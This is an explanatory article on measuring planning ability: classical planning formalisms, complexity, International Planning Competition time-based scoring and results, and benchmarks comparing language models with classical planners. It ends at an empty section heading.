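# Measuring planning ability in AI systems and the role of computation time

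## What is planning, and what does it cost to compute?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planning program takes a description of the current situation, the possible actions and a goal, and looks for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. The field began in the 1960s with work on Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Since 1998, researchers have run the International Planning Competition, which tests many programs on the same tasks under the same limits. Large language models, which generate text from patterns learned in training, now write plans too.

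Given enough time, a program that tries every possibility can solve any task with finitely many states, so a correct plan alone is not sufficient evidence of planning ability. The number of tasks a system solves therefore depends on how long the tester lets it run.

### The planning task

Cashmore (2020), in *Lab 1*, a session of a planning summer school, gives a short definition: planning is "the act of thinking before acting". The formal definition that the field works with covers only the problem and its solution, not the mental process, about which there are rival definitions. In the version of Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2025), in *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, a classical planning task has six parts:

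- S, a finite set of states;
- s₀, the initial state;
- G, the set of goal states;
- A, the set of actions, of which only some are applicable in any one state;
- f, the transition function, where f(a, s) is the state that follows when action a is applied in state s;
- c, the cost of each action, which is never negative.

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads to a goal state, where each action can be taken in the state that the earlier ones produce. The transition function is the world model, which lets a program work out the result of an action without carrying it out.

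There are usually too many states to list, so planners describe each state by the facts that are true in it. An action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it), an add list (facts it makes true) and a delete list (facts it makes false). To get the next state, the planner removes the facts on the delete list from the old state and puts in those on the add list. This format is called STRIPS, after the Stanford Research Institute's planning system of 1971.

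A small delivery task, simplified from the parcel example that opens *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011), shows the whole procedure. The task has one truck, one package and two cities, Paris and Lyon. The truck starts in Paris and the package in Lyon, and the goal is to have the package in Paris. The truck can drive between the cities and can load or unload the package in either one. For instance, the preconditions for loading the package in Lyon are that the truck and the package are both there. Loading it adds the fact that the package is in the truck and deletes the fact that the package is in Lyon.

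| Action applied | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| none (initial state) | truck in Paris, package in Lyon |
| drive from Paris to Lyon | truck in Lyon, package in Lyon |
| load in Lyon | truck in Lyon, package in truck |
| drive from Lyon to Paris | truck in Paris, package in truck |
| unload in Paris | truck in Paris, package in Paris |

The four actions in the left-hand column are the plan. The task has only six states, because the truck can be in two places and the package in three. From the initial state, the truck can carry out six sequences of four actions, and just one of them delivers the package.

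A longer plan can also be valid. The truck could drive to Lyon, back to Paris and to Lyon again before loading anything, for a total of six actions. Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, though lower-cost plans are better. Optimal planning requires a plan with the lowest possible cost, which here is the one with four actions. Katz and colleagues warn against comparing programs built for one of these problems with programs built for the other. Checking that a plan is valid is quick, since it only involves applying the actions one by one and seeing whether the preconditions hold. Checking that a plan is optimal requires proving that no lower-cost plan exists, which can be as hard as planning itself.

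Most researchers write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which Drew McDermott and his colleagues created for the first competition in 1998. A PDDL task comes in two parts. The domain part holds the kinds of facts and the actions, and the problem part holds the objects, the initial state and the goal. The driving action looks like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
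  :precondition (at ?t ?from)
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

The names with question marks are placeholders. A planner fills them with every suitable combination of objects, so the same four lines work for two cities or two hundred. One program can also handle a domain that its programmers never saw.

### What the classical setting leaves out

Nau and Ghallab list eight simplifying assumptions of classical planning in *Measuring the Performance of Automated Planning Systems*. The planner is assumed to have complete knowledge of the state; without it, a plan has to work from every situation that might be the real one, or include steps that gather information. Actions are assumed to have certain effects; if they don't, a fixed sequence may fail halfway, and the planner needs a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action. Actions are also assumed to take no time;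 if they have durations, the planner must schedule them, and some may overlap. The goal is assumed to concern only the final state; otherwise the planner must also respect conditions along the way, such as a road that the truck may never use. The number of states is assumed to be finite; if it is infinite, a search may go on forever. Finally, only the planner's own actions are assumed to change the world, even while the planner is still computing; otherwise a plan may be out of date before it is finished.

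According to Nau and Ghallab, most practical problems break these assumptions. In one of their examples, someone planning the movements of ships must account for weather, currents and the behaviour of the crews. Researchers still use the classical setting because it is exact. Anyone can check a plan, and researchers can translate some of the richer problems into classical ones.

### The blocks world

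According to Slaney and Thiébaux in *Blocks World*, the example that planning researchers have used most since the 1960s is a table with some blocks on it. Gupta and Nau (1992) give the usual rules in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*. Each block sits either on the table or on exactly one other block, and has at most one block on top of it. A block with nothing on it is clear. The only action is to move one clear block, either onto another clear block or to the table, which has room for all of them. The task is to turn one arrangement into another. A second version, in course material from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, has a robot arm and four actions: pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, stack a block on another, and unstack a block from another. Each move in the first version takes two actions in the second.

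A famous instance with three blocks shows why the order of actions matters. Block C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A planner that starts by getting A on B will move C to the table and put A on B, but then it can't move B onto C without taking A off again. If it starts by putting B on C, A is buried under both. The solution interleaves work on the two halves of the goal by moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

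A planner can easily find some plan in the blocks world by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up, which moves no block more than twice. Gupta and Nau proved that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. They traced the difficulty to what they call deadlocks. For example, block A must go from one stack to a second, block D must go from the second to the first, and each sits above the other's destination. One of them has to go on the table first. When many deadlocks overlap, moving a well-chosen block resolves several at once, but it is hard to tell which block to choose.

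In practice, finding nearly shortest plans is much easier than finding the shortest ones. A program by Slaney and Thiebaux, in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, found nearly shortest plans for ten thousand blocks in a second, while their program for optimal plans could handle about 150 blocks. Whether a system can solve the blocks world therefore depends on which of the two problems is meant. The method for nearly shortest plans uses no search. It follows a fixed procedure that works for every arrangement, so success with it is weak evidence about tasks for which no such procedure exists.

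### How the work grows

Where there is no recipe, a planner has to search, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. If b actions are applicable at each step, there are b choices for the first action and b more after each of those, which makes about bᵈ sequences of d actions. With ten choices per step, a twenty-step plan has 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need more than three thousand years to check them all. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster could check all the sequences for a plan only three steps longer.

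Many sequences lead to the same state, so a program that records the states it has visited can avoid much repetition. But the number of states also grows quickly, since a description with n facts, each true or false, allows up to 2ⁿ states. With twelve cities and ten packages, the delivery company's truck and packages can be arranged in about 1.65 trillion ways. Nau and Ghallab remark that even simple tasks can have more states than the universe has particles, although classical planning looks trivial because it is just the search for a path in a graph.

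Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for tasks written with true-or-false facts. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (a polynomial in the size of the input), however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem belongs to this class and, in the worst case, is as hard as any problem in it.

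The proof has two parts. The first bounds the memory that planning requires. With n facts, a shortest plan has fewer than 2ⁿ steps, since a longer one would visit some state twice and could skip the loop. To find out whether a plan of at most that length leads from one state to another, a program can try every state as a halfway point and check each half the same way. About n halvings reduce the length to one step, so the program needs to keep only about n states in memory at a time, although it may run for an extremely long time. In the second part, Bylander encoded the rules of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, as planning actions, so that a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. Any problem in PSPACE can therefore be translated into a planning task.

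A planner that was fast on every task could be used to quickly solve every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains all the NP problems and probably harder ones. Almost no computer scientist expects such a planner to exist, though nobody has proved it impossible. Some tasks with short descriptions also have no short plans, so writing the answer down takes exponential time. The PSPACE result concerns the worst case, and particular tasks can still be easy. The delivery company, for example, can always carry its packages one at a time.

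Simpler actions do not make planning much easier. Bylander showed that the problem stays PSPACE-complete when every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) report in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* that the exact complexity is still open for actions with one precondition and one effect. For problems with only six facts, they needed about two weeks on one processor core to establish that no shortest plan is longer than 39 actions.

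Complexity classes describe running time only coarsely. In *Time and Space Bounds for Planning*, Bäckström and Jonsson derived more specific bounds. For large families of tasks with v true-or-false variables, a planner can finish in time close to 2ᵛ, so each additional variable roughly doubles the worst-case time. A clearly better guarantee would refute a standard conjecture about logic problems.

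### What a heuristic does

To keep the search manageable, planners leave most possibilities unexamined. They choose which state to examine next using a heuristic, which is an estimate of how far a state is from the goal. The best-known method, A*, scores each state as g + h, where g is the cost of reaching it from the start and h is the estimated cost from there to the goal. It always continues from the state with the lowest score. If h never exceeds the true cost of reaching the goal, A* is certain to return an optimal plan.

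A common way to get an estimate is to solve an easier task in which actions can add facts but never delete them. In the delivery example, a truck that has driven from Paris to Lyon would be in both cities at once. It could load in Lyon and unload in Paris without driving back, so the easier task takes three actions instead of the real task's four. The estimate is a little low, which is acceptable because A* needs an estimate that is never too high.

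The saving appears when there are more roads. If we add ten cities, each one drive away from every other city, up to twelve actions are applicable in a state, so there are up to 12⁴ = 20,736 sequences of four actions. A search that works outwards from the start and keeps track of visited states examines between 14 and 24 states before it finds the plan. A* with the estimate above examines four. After the first step, driving to Lyon scores 1 + 3 = 4, while driving to any of the ten new cities scores 1 + 4 = 5 because the truck must still get to Lyon, so A* never examines those ten states.

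With longer plans, the difference can determine whether a planner finishes at all. But estimates also take time to compute, and a poor one sends the search the wrong way. Katz and colleagues call A* extremely inefficient when any plan will do, since it spends most of its effort ruling out better ones. Fast Downward, Helmert's planner, derives its estimates automatically from the task description by solving small pieces of the task.

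### How a language model produces a plan

A language model instead writes a plan as part of its text answer to a task that the user describes in English or PDDL. It writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the network uses all the text so far to compute the probability of every possible next token, and the program picks one. The model has no separate transition function to rule out impossible actions, such as loading a package onto a truck that is in another city. Any world model it has is in the numbers that training set inside the network, and that world model may be wrong.

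Classical planners are normally sound, meaning that any plan they return is valid. A language model's plans are not guaranteed to be valid, so Katz and colleagues insist that researchers pair the model with a validator, a program that runs through the plan and checks every precondition.

Many recent models write at length before they answer, in what are called reasoning tokens. A model may use them to write down the state after each action and to start again when it reaches a dead end, which amounts to a search in words. Each token requires another pass through the network, so the number of reasoning tokens is a rough measure of the computation used on the task, as opposed to the computation used in training. The measure is rough because a pass requires more computation in a larger network and after a longer text.

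Three systems can return the same four actions for the package in Lyon: a program that lists thousands of action sequences, A* with a good heuristic, and a language model that writes pages of reasoning tokens. All three have solved the task under the formal definition, which sets no limit on computation. Yet Bylander began his paper by observing that "no intelligent creature has the time to perform intractable computations". How much computation may a system use to find a plan and still get credit for being able to plan?

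## How do planning competitions put time into the score?

The International Planning Competition gives every planner the same amount of time and memory for each task, and in one part of the competition a plan also earns fewer points the longer the planner takes to find it. According to *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026), the first competitions measured how many tasks a planner solved, while those of 2004 and 2006 counted the domains in which a planner beat all its rivals. The competition introduced points for plan quality in 2008 and points for speed in 2014.

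### Tracks, entries and limits

*The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) describes the five tracks of the 2023 edition. The classical track is the oldest. The numeric track adds quantities such as fuel to the task description. In the hierarchical track, the description includes known ways of breaking a large job into smaller ones (a "hierarchical task network", or HTN). Programs in the learning track first train on easy tasks from a domain and then plan for new, mostly harder ones. In the probabilistic track, actions can have uncertain effects, and the programs collect rewards over a fixed number of steps.

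A later edition, in 2026, had a numeric track, and the organisers presented its results at the field's main conference, according to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *GOALS@ICAPS Recap* (2026). The International Planning Competition's *call for domains* also announced a first track for epistemic planning, where a plan has to deal with what the agents know. There seems to have been no classical track in 2026, so the 2023 rules are still the latest for classical planning.

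Entrants submit the source code of a planner rather than plans, with a recipe for a container, a package that holds the program and all the software it needs. The organisers build the container and run it on tasks the entrants have not seen. Percassi (2026) explains in the *Last Call for Participation* for the 2026 numeric track that this stops anyone from fine-tuning a planner to the final tasks. For the 2023 classical track, the organisers used seven new domains with 20 tasks each. They let entrants fix bugs after test runs on some of these tasks, and reviewed each fix to make sure it didn't adapt the planner to those tasks.

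Running everything centrally also makes the times comparable, since all the programs in a track use the same kind of machine. The learning track ran each planner on one core of an Intel Xeon Gold 6130 server processor, without a graphics processor. The limits were as follows:

| Track in 2023 | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Classical and numeric, optimal and satisficing | 30 minutes per task | 8 GiB |
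| Classical and numeric, agile | 5 minutes per task | 8 GiB |
| Hierarchical, all subtracks | 30 minutes per task | 8 GB |
| Learning | 24 hours of training per domain, then 30 minutes per task | 32 GiB, then 8 GiB |
| Probabilistic | 60 minutes of tuning, then 4 minutes per trial | 32 GB (as announced) |

### The scoring rules

The classical, numeric and hierarchical tracks each have an optimal, a satisficing and an agile subtrack. In every subtrack, a planner earns between 0 and 1 point per task. In the classical and numeric tracks, a planner's total score is the sum of these points.

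In the optimal subtrack, a planner gets 1 point for each task for which it finds a lowest-cost plan within 30 minutes, and 0 otherwise. Its total is called coverage. A plan found after two seconds scores the same as one found after 29 minutes, so a planner can spend the first ten minutes computing a better heuristic without losing points for the delay.

In the satisficing subtrack, a solved task earns C\*/C, where C is the cost of the best plan the planner found within 30 minutes and C\* is the cost of a reference plan. If the truck in the delivery example takes six actions to fetch the package when four would do, its plan earns 4/6, or 0.67. Planners may return successive plans, and only the lowest-cost one counts, which favours anytime algorithms. Taitler and colleagues stress that the reference plan should not depend on the entrants. If it were the best plan any entrant found, one planner's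 score could fall because another had entered. The organisers found optimal reference plans for most tasks and had to use an entrant's plan in very few cases.

The agile subtrack ignores the cost of the plan and scores only the time T, in seconds, that the planner needs to find one:

- 1 point if T is at most 1;
- 1 − log(T)/log(300) points if T is between 1 and 300;
- 0 points if the planner finds no plan within 300 seconds.

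The hierarchical and learning tracks put 1800 in place of 300, since their planners have 30 minutes.

Planners also need to be sound. Under the rules in the International Planning Competition's *Proceedings of the Hierarchical Task Network (HTN) Track* (2023), one invalid plan makes every task in that domain count as unsolved, and invalid plans in a second domain disqualify the planner. The learning track had the same penalty.

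### The agile rule in numbers

A plan found in 10 seconds earns 1 − log(10)/log(300), which is about 0.60, and one found in 100 seconds earns 0.19. Because the formula is logarithmic, each doubling of the time lowers the score by about 0.12, whether from 1 second to 2 or from 150 seconds to 300.

| Time to the first plan | Score with a 300-second limit | Score with an 1800-second limit |
|---|---|---|
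| 1 second or less | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 seconds | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 10 seconds | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 100 seconds | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 300 seconds | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The rule can reverse the ranking that coverage would give. If one planner solves only 10 tasks, each in one second, it scores 10. Another planner that solves 20 tasks, each in 100 seconds, has twice the coverage but scores 20 × 0.19, or about 3.9. To match the first planner's score, it would have to solve its 20 tasks in about 17 seconds each, because a plan found in that time earns half a point.

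If the score fell linearly with time instead of logarithmically, so that a plan earned 1 − T/300, the second planner would win by 13.3 points to about 10. The planners' results are the same in both calculations, but the two formulas weigh speed against coverage differently.

### The results of 2023

Fišer and Pommerening (2023), two of the organisers, announced the results in the slides *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks*, which give the scores to two decimals. DecStar won the agile subtrack. Scorpion Maidu and Levitron, two related planners by the same team, shared first place in the satisficing subtrack. Both subtracks used the same 140 tasks, so the highest possible score in each was 140.

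| Planner | Agile score | Satisficing score |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (baseline) | 40.28 | 68.76 |
| DecStar | 40.25 | 62.85 |
| Fast Downward Stone Soup | 37.82 | 70.88 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 35.93 | 71.86 |
| Levitron | 35.61 | 71.79 |

The agile winner came eighth of 22 entrants in the satisficing subtrack, and the two satisficing winners came fifth and sixth in the agile one. Fast Downward Stone Soup was runner-up in both. These rankings don't isolate the effect of the scoring rules, because teams could enter a different configuration of their planner in each subtrack. DecStar's agile version, for example, drops landmarks (facts that must become true at some point in every plan) to compute faster. Lequen and colleagues note that it solves fewer tasks in some domains as a result.

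Scorpion Maidu's scores in Ricochet Robots, a puzzle in which a moving robot stops only when it hits a wall or another robot, show how much time matters. It scored 11.36 in the satisficing subtrack, so it must have solved at least 12 of the 20 tasks within half an hour. Its agile score was 1.57, about what it would have earned by solving two tasks in three and a half seconds each.

The organisers included LAMA, which won the competition in 2011, as a non-competing baseline. No entrant beat it in the agile subtrack, though its lead over DecStar was only 0.03 points, about what a planner loses by taking 12 seconds instead of 10 on one task. Only three entrants beat it in the satisficing subtrack.

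This result led Lequen and colleagues to ask whether planners that don't aim for optimal plans had improved at all. They collected 29 planners from across the competition's history, repaired old code where necessary, and ran everything on modern processors with 30 minutes and 4 GiB per task. The tasks came from 42 domains, none of them from 2023. They measured coverage, the number of tasks solved, because it was the only measure that every planner had been built to do well on. LAMA's 2011 version solved 781 tasks, DecStar 801, Scorpion Maidu 895 and Levitron 953. The highest coverage had risen at every competition since 2008. So LAMA, which no 2023 entrant could beat for speed, was well behind several of them in coverage. Some of that gap may come from the different tasks, but LAMA's agile result alone would have been poor evidence that planners had stopped improving.

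Ragnarok won the optimal subtrack by solving 77 tasks. The organisers also ran a blind search, which uses no heuristic, as a baseline. It solved 50 tasks, beating 11 of the 22 entrants. Part of the reason is the Rubik's Cube domain, which needs actions whose effects depend on the situation. Half of the entrants supported such actions poorly or not at all. But even without that domain, the blind search solved 42 tasks, while the organisers' other baseline, which used a well-known heuristic, solved 34. This subtrack gives full credit for a plan found within half an hour, regardless of how the planner found it.

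More time does not always lead to better plans. PANDADealer won all the hierarchical subtracks for totally ordered tasks, where the smaller jobs come in a fixed sequence. Olz, Höller and Bercher (2023) report in *The PANDADealer System for Totally Ordered HTN Planning in the 2023 IPC* that they entered three configurations in the satisficing subtrack. Two kept looking for better plans until the 30 minutes were up. The third, designed for the agile subtrack, stopped at its first plan but ranked highest. They suspect that landmarks led it to better plans from the start, but they had not yet tested this.

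### The learning track and its two clocks

A program that learns can do much of its computation before it sees a test task. The learning track therefore has separate time limits for learning and planning, and each entry consists of a learner and a planner. For each of ten domains, the organisers gave the learner about 99 easy tasks and up to 24 hours. The learner stored what it had learned in a file, which the planner could then use on 90 new tasks from the same domain, with 30 minutes for each. A third of the new tasks were easy, a third medium and a third hard. In the blocks world, the easy tasks had between 5 and 30 blocks and the hard ones between 160 and 500.

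In earlier editions, entrants did the training on their own machines. In 2023 the organisers did it, mainly so that others could reproduce the results. This also limited the computation used in training, which each team had previously decided for itself. The score still does not count that computation. Spread over the 90 test tasks, 24 hours of training comes to 16 minutes per task, which is more than half of the time allowed for planning.

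Seipp and Segovia-Aguas (2023), who ran the track, report the results in *IPC 2023*. They calculated both the quality score and an agile score with the 1800-second limit, but gave awards only for quality because both scores produced the same ranking. GOFAI won with 508.5 out of 900. It learns which actions are likely to occur in a plan and mostly leaves out the others. LAMA (517.6) and Fast Downward Stone Soup (574.1) scored higher without training on the domains. A day of training on easy tasks therefore did not guarantee an advantage over good general-purpose search.

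Hardware also affected the results. Muninn, a planner that uses neural networks, was designed for graphics processors but competed on an ordinary processor core, where it scored 226.3. The organisers had intended to offer a second environment with graphics processors, but cancelled it because only Muninn's team wanted it. Taitler and colleagues acknowledge that the environment heavily disfavoured Muninn's approach, so its score reflects the unsuitable hardware as well as its planning ability. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (2025) has since used domains from this track to test language models.

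### Objections to the rules

The time limits are conventions, and nothing about the tasks makes 300 seconds the right limit for a classical planner or 1800 seconds the right limit for a hierarchical one. The International Planning Competition's *Probabilistic and Reinforcement Learning Track* page announced two minutes per trial, but the organisers eventually allowed four. Such choices affect what people build. The team that won the probabilistic track entered a faster variant of its method to stay within the four minutes.

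In the optimal subtrack, a plan found just before the 30-minute limit earns a full point, and one found just after it earns nothing. The agile rule has no such sharp cutoff, because a plan found just before the limit is worth almost nothing, but the limit affects the value of every plan that takes longer than a second. With 1800 in the formula, the planner that solves 20 tasks in 100 seconds each scores 7.7 instead of 3.9. It would overtake its faster rival only if the limit were above 10,000 seconds, which is nearly three hours. As the limit grows, the agile score of a fixed set of results approaches coverage. Agile scores from the classical and hierarchical tracks are on different scales because their limits differ.

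According to Taitler and colleagues, the organisers use a logarithm to account for the exponential growth in the difficulty of tasks, and they keep the score flat for the first second so that tiny differences don't matter. If each additional package makes a delivery task take ten times as long, for example, then with the logarithm and the 300-second limit each one lowers a planner's score by 0.40 points. If the score fell in a straight line instead, going from 1 second to 10 would lower it by only 0.03 points and going from 10 to 100 would lower it by 0.30, so nearly all of the score would depend on the hardest tasks that the planner could still solve.

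This is a good reason if the score is meant to show how a planner's running time grows, but a weaker one if it is meant to show how useful the planner is. For someone waiting for a delivery plan, an increase from 1 second to 10 hardly matters, while an increase from 10 seconds to 100 might, yet both lower the score by the same amount. The organisers of the hierarchical track acknowledge a bias of this kind in their proceedings, writing that agile scoring "favors short running times over robustness". They added the satisficing and optimal subtracks in 2023, after an edition that had only agile scoring.

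Another objection concerns portfolios, which are planners that contain several other planners and divide the available time among them. In *Hapori MIPlan*, Ferber, Katz and colleagues (2023) describe one whose schedule comes directly from the competition's rules. They ran planners from earlier competitions on tasks from 92 domains, then used an optimisation program to calculate how many seconds each planner should get to reach the highest possible score on a selection of those tasks within the time limit. For the 300-second agile subtrack, the program selected 37 components and gave each between 1 and 41 seconds. It selected 82 for the 1800-second satisficing subtrack, but only 8 for the optimal subtrack, which has the same limit. One of those 8 got 861 seconds.

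A different time limit would have produced a different program, so the score depends on both the planner and the limit. The order of the components also matters under the agile rule. If the only planner that can solve a task in a second starts after 150 seconds, the task earns 0.12 points instead of 1. Ferber and colleagues put their agile components in random order. Their portfolio came eighth in the optimal subtrack and twelfth in each of the other two, partly because of programming errors. The best possible schedule for the training tasks may not work well in seven new domains.

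Other portfolios did better. Ragnarok, Scorpion Maidu and Levitron are all portfolios, and the teams behind 25 of the 65 classical entries described their planners as portfolios. Taitler and colleagues report two main criticisms of the approach. A portfolio can beat one of its own components even though that component contributes most of the performance, which makes it hard to say who deserves the credit. It is also harder to learn from a portfolio's success than from that of a single method. They allowed portfolios anyway, because they saw no clear way to define them. LAMA, for example, runs several search algorithms with several heuristics, but hardly anyone calls it a portfolio. They also argue that any fixed definition would give teams a reason to develop techniques that get around it, whether or not those techniques were useful.

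## How well do language models plan on tasks whose answers can be checked?

On 360 tasks modelled on the 2023 competition, the best language model tested in early 2026 solved slightly more than the best classical planner, though it used far more computation. In 2023, language models could not reliably solve blocks-world tasks with five blocks. A program checked the plans in both cases, so the results don't depend on anyone's opinion of whether a plan looks reasonable.

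### How such a test works

Researchers first generate new tasks, because a model might have seen the solutions to published ones in its training text, a problem known as contamination. They then give the model each task's PDDL description and ask for a plan. The task counts as solved only if a validator accepts the plan.

Many researchers then repeat the test with every meaningful name replaced by a random string, which they call obfuscation. The driving action from the delivery example might then look like this:

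```
(:action qzv
  :parameters (?x1 - hbt ?x2 ?x3 - wkd)
  :precondition (mfo ?x1 ?x2)
  :effect (and (mfo ?x1 ?x3) (not (mfo ?x1 ?x2))))
```

Obfuscating the names in a problem leaves its structure unchanged, so it makes no difference to a classical planner, which only checks which names match. But a language model can no longer use what it learned in training about trucks and cities. If its score drops sharply, it was probably relying on familiar words.

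### PlanBench and the first reasoning models

Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University developed PlanBench in 2022 and published it in 2023. Its best-known part has 600 blocks-world tasks with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. Another version, Mystery Blocksworld, disguises the same tasks by renaming the actions and facts.

For two years, new models made slow progress on these tasks. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that the best ordinary language model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain tasks, and that no ordinary model reached 5% on the disguised ones. Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 plain tasks but only one disguised task. When the prompt included a translation back into the usual names, GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the disguised tasks, although a model that could apply the translation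 and then plan should have reached its usual score of about 35%.

OpenAI's o1-preview, which came out in September 2024, was one of the first models to write long stretches of reasoning tokens before answering. It did far better than its predecessors:

| Version of the 600 tasks | o1-preview: solved | o1-preview: average time | Fast Downward: solved | Fast Downward: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
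| Plain blocks world | 97.8% | 40 seconds | 100% | 0.265 seconds |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 52.8% | 83 seconds | 100% | 0.265 seconds |
| Random strings | 37.3% | 111 seconds | 100% | 0.265 seconds |

*Planning in Strawberry Fields*, a follow-up by Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), found a similar pattern in a delivery domain called Logistics, where o1-preview solved 94% of 200 tasks, and 52% after obfuscation. The model also did much worse on larger tasks, solving only 23.6% of 110 plain blocks-world tasks with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps.

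The researchers also made the goals of 100 small tasks impossible. o1-preview correctly identified 27 of these as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19, and gave a full, necessarily wrong plan for the other 54. When tasks used random names, it also declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Its judgements about whether a task could be solved were therefore unreliable, whereas a classical planner can prove that no plan exists by searching every reachable state without finding the goal.

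### The argument about cost and guarantees

Valmeekam and colleagues argued that accuracy was no longer enough to compare such systems. An earlier model's running time depended only on the length of its answer, so there had been little reason to measure it. A reasoning model determines how many hidden tokens it generates before it answers, and the customer pays for them. o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 tasks, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4 and $0.65 for GPT-4o. Fast Downward ran on a personal computer at almost no cost, was about 150 times faster than o1-preview even on the plain tasks, and produces plans that are guaranteed to be correct.

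The researchers suggested two cheaper ways to use a language model. It can translate a description into PDDL and leave the planning to a classical planner, or it can propose plans to a validator, which sends back the errors until a plan passes. In an earlier test, a system that used a validator this way solved 82% of a sample of the plain tasks, and it never returns an invalid plan.

These are good reasons to prefer a classical planner for blocks-world tasks, but they don't show that o1-preview couldn't plan. People are also slower than Fast Downward and make mistakes. The dollar figures date from the model's first week on sale, and the researchers suspected that this early version had a cap on its reasoning tokens, which would have lowered both its cost and its score. Fast Downward solved each of the 600 PlanBench tasks in a fraction of a second, so the results don't show how much harder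 the tasks could get before the planner failed too.

### Language models against competition winners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used tasks that are hard for both language models and planners. Their paper, which succeeds *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, was revised in 2026 to include newer models. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the competition's 2023 learning track, with the same range of sizes as the competition's test tasks. The blocks-world tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some of the plans that the planner LAMA found for them have more than a thousand steps.

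Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. Any valid plan counted. The classical planners were LAMA and two winners from 2023, DecStar (agile track) and Scorpion Maidu (satisficing track).

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
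|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The improvement between generations is much too large to be chance. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks, and GPT-5, released later in 2025, solved 205. The lead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro over the planner Scorpion Maidu could more easily be chance. The scores by domain imply that only Gemini solved at least 45 of the tasks and only the planner solved at least 34. If a coin toss had decided which of the two solved each of these 79 tasks, a gap of 11 or more would appear about a quarter of the time.

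The choice of domains matters more than luck. In the table below, the number after each arrow is the model's score with random names.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 → 12 | 34 → 31 |
| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 → 33 | 44 → 40 |
| Floortile (robots paint a floor) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 → 3 | 25 → 18 |
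| Miconic (run a lift) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 → 28 | 36 → 35 |
| Rovers (explore a planet) | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 → 10 | 16 → 15 |
| Sokoban (push boxes into place) | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 → 7 | 15 → 14 |
| Spanner (collect tools, tighten nuts) | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 → 38 | 45 → 44 |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 → 21 | 30 → 34 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro leads because of its results in Childsnack and Spanner. In the other six domains it solved 156 tasks, fewer than DecStar (158), LAMA (171) or Scorpion Maidu (181). The planners would have been clearly ahead if the competition had included more domains like Rovers, while more domains like Spanner would have widened Gemini's lead.

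Corrêa and colleagues observe that the models do especially well on tasks where the same pattern of actions repeats, such as Spanner. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way path to a gate and needs a new spanner for each nut. Picking up every spanner on the way solves every task, so a model that finds this strategy has little left to work out. Planners such as LAMA struggle because their estimates ignore the facts that actions make false. In the simplified task used for the estimate, a spanner never wears out, so one seems to be enough for all the nuts, and the estimate does not show that leaving the others behind is a mistake.

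Models can still fail on repetitive tasks. In Miconic, the lift can fetch and deliver passengers one at a time, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on nine tasks that all three planners solved. Plan length is a likely cause, since these tasks have up to 470 passengers and a single mistake in a thousand steps makes a plan invalid. Still, GPT-5 wrote one valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps.

In the blocks world, Gemini's reasoning often follows the well-known method of first putting every block on the table, so the 34 tasks it solved mainly show that it can keep track of a very large number of blocks. Sokoban has no such method, and a box pushed into a corner can never be moved out. Gemini solved 15 Sokoban tasks, and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

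Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu have different strengths, so they would work well in combination. Between them, they solved at least 279 of the 360 tasks.

### What happens when the names change

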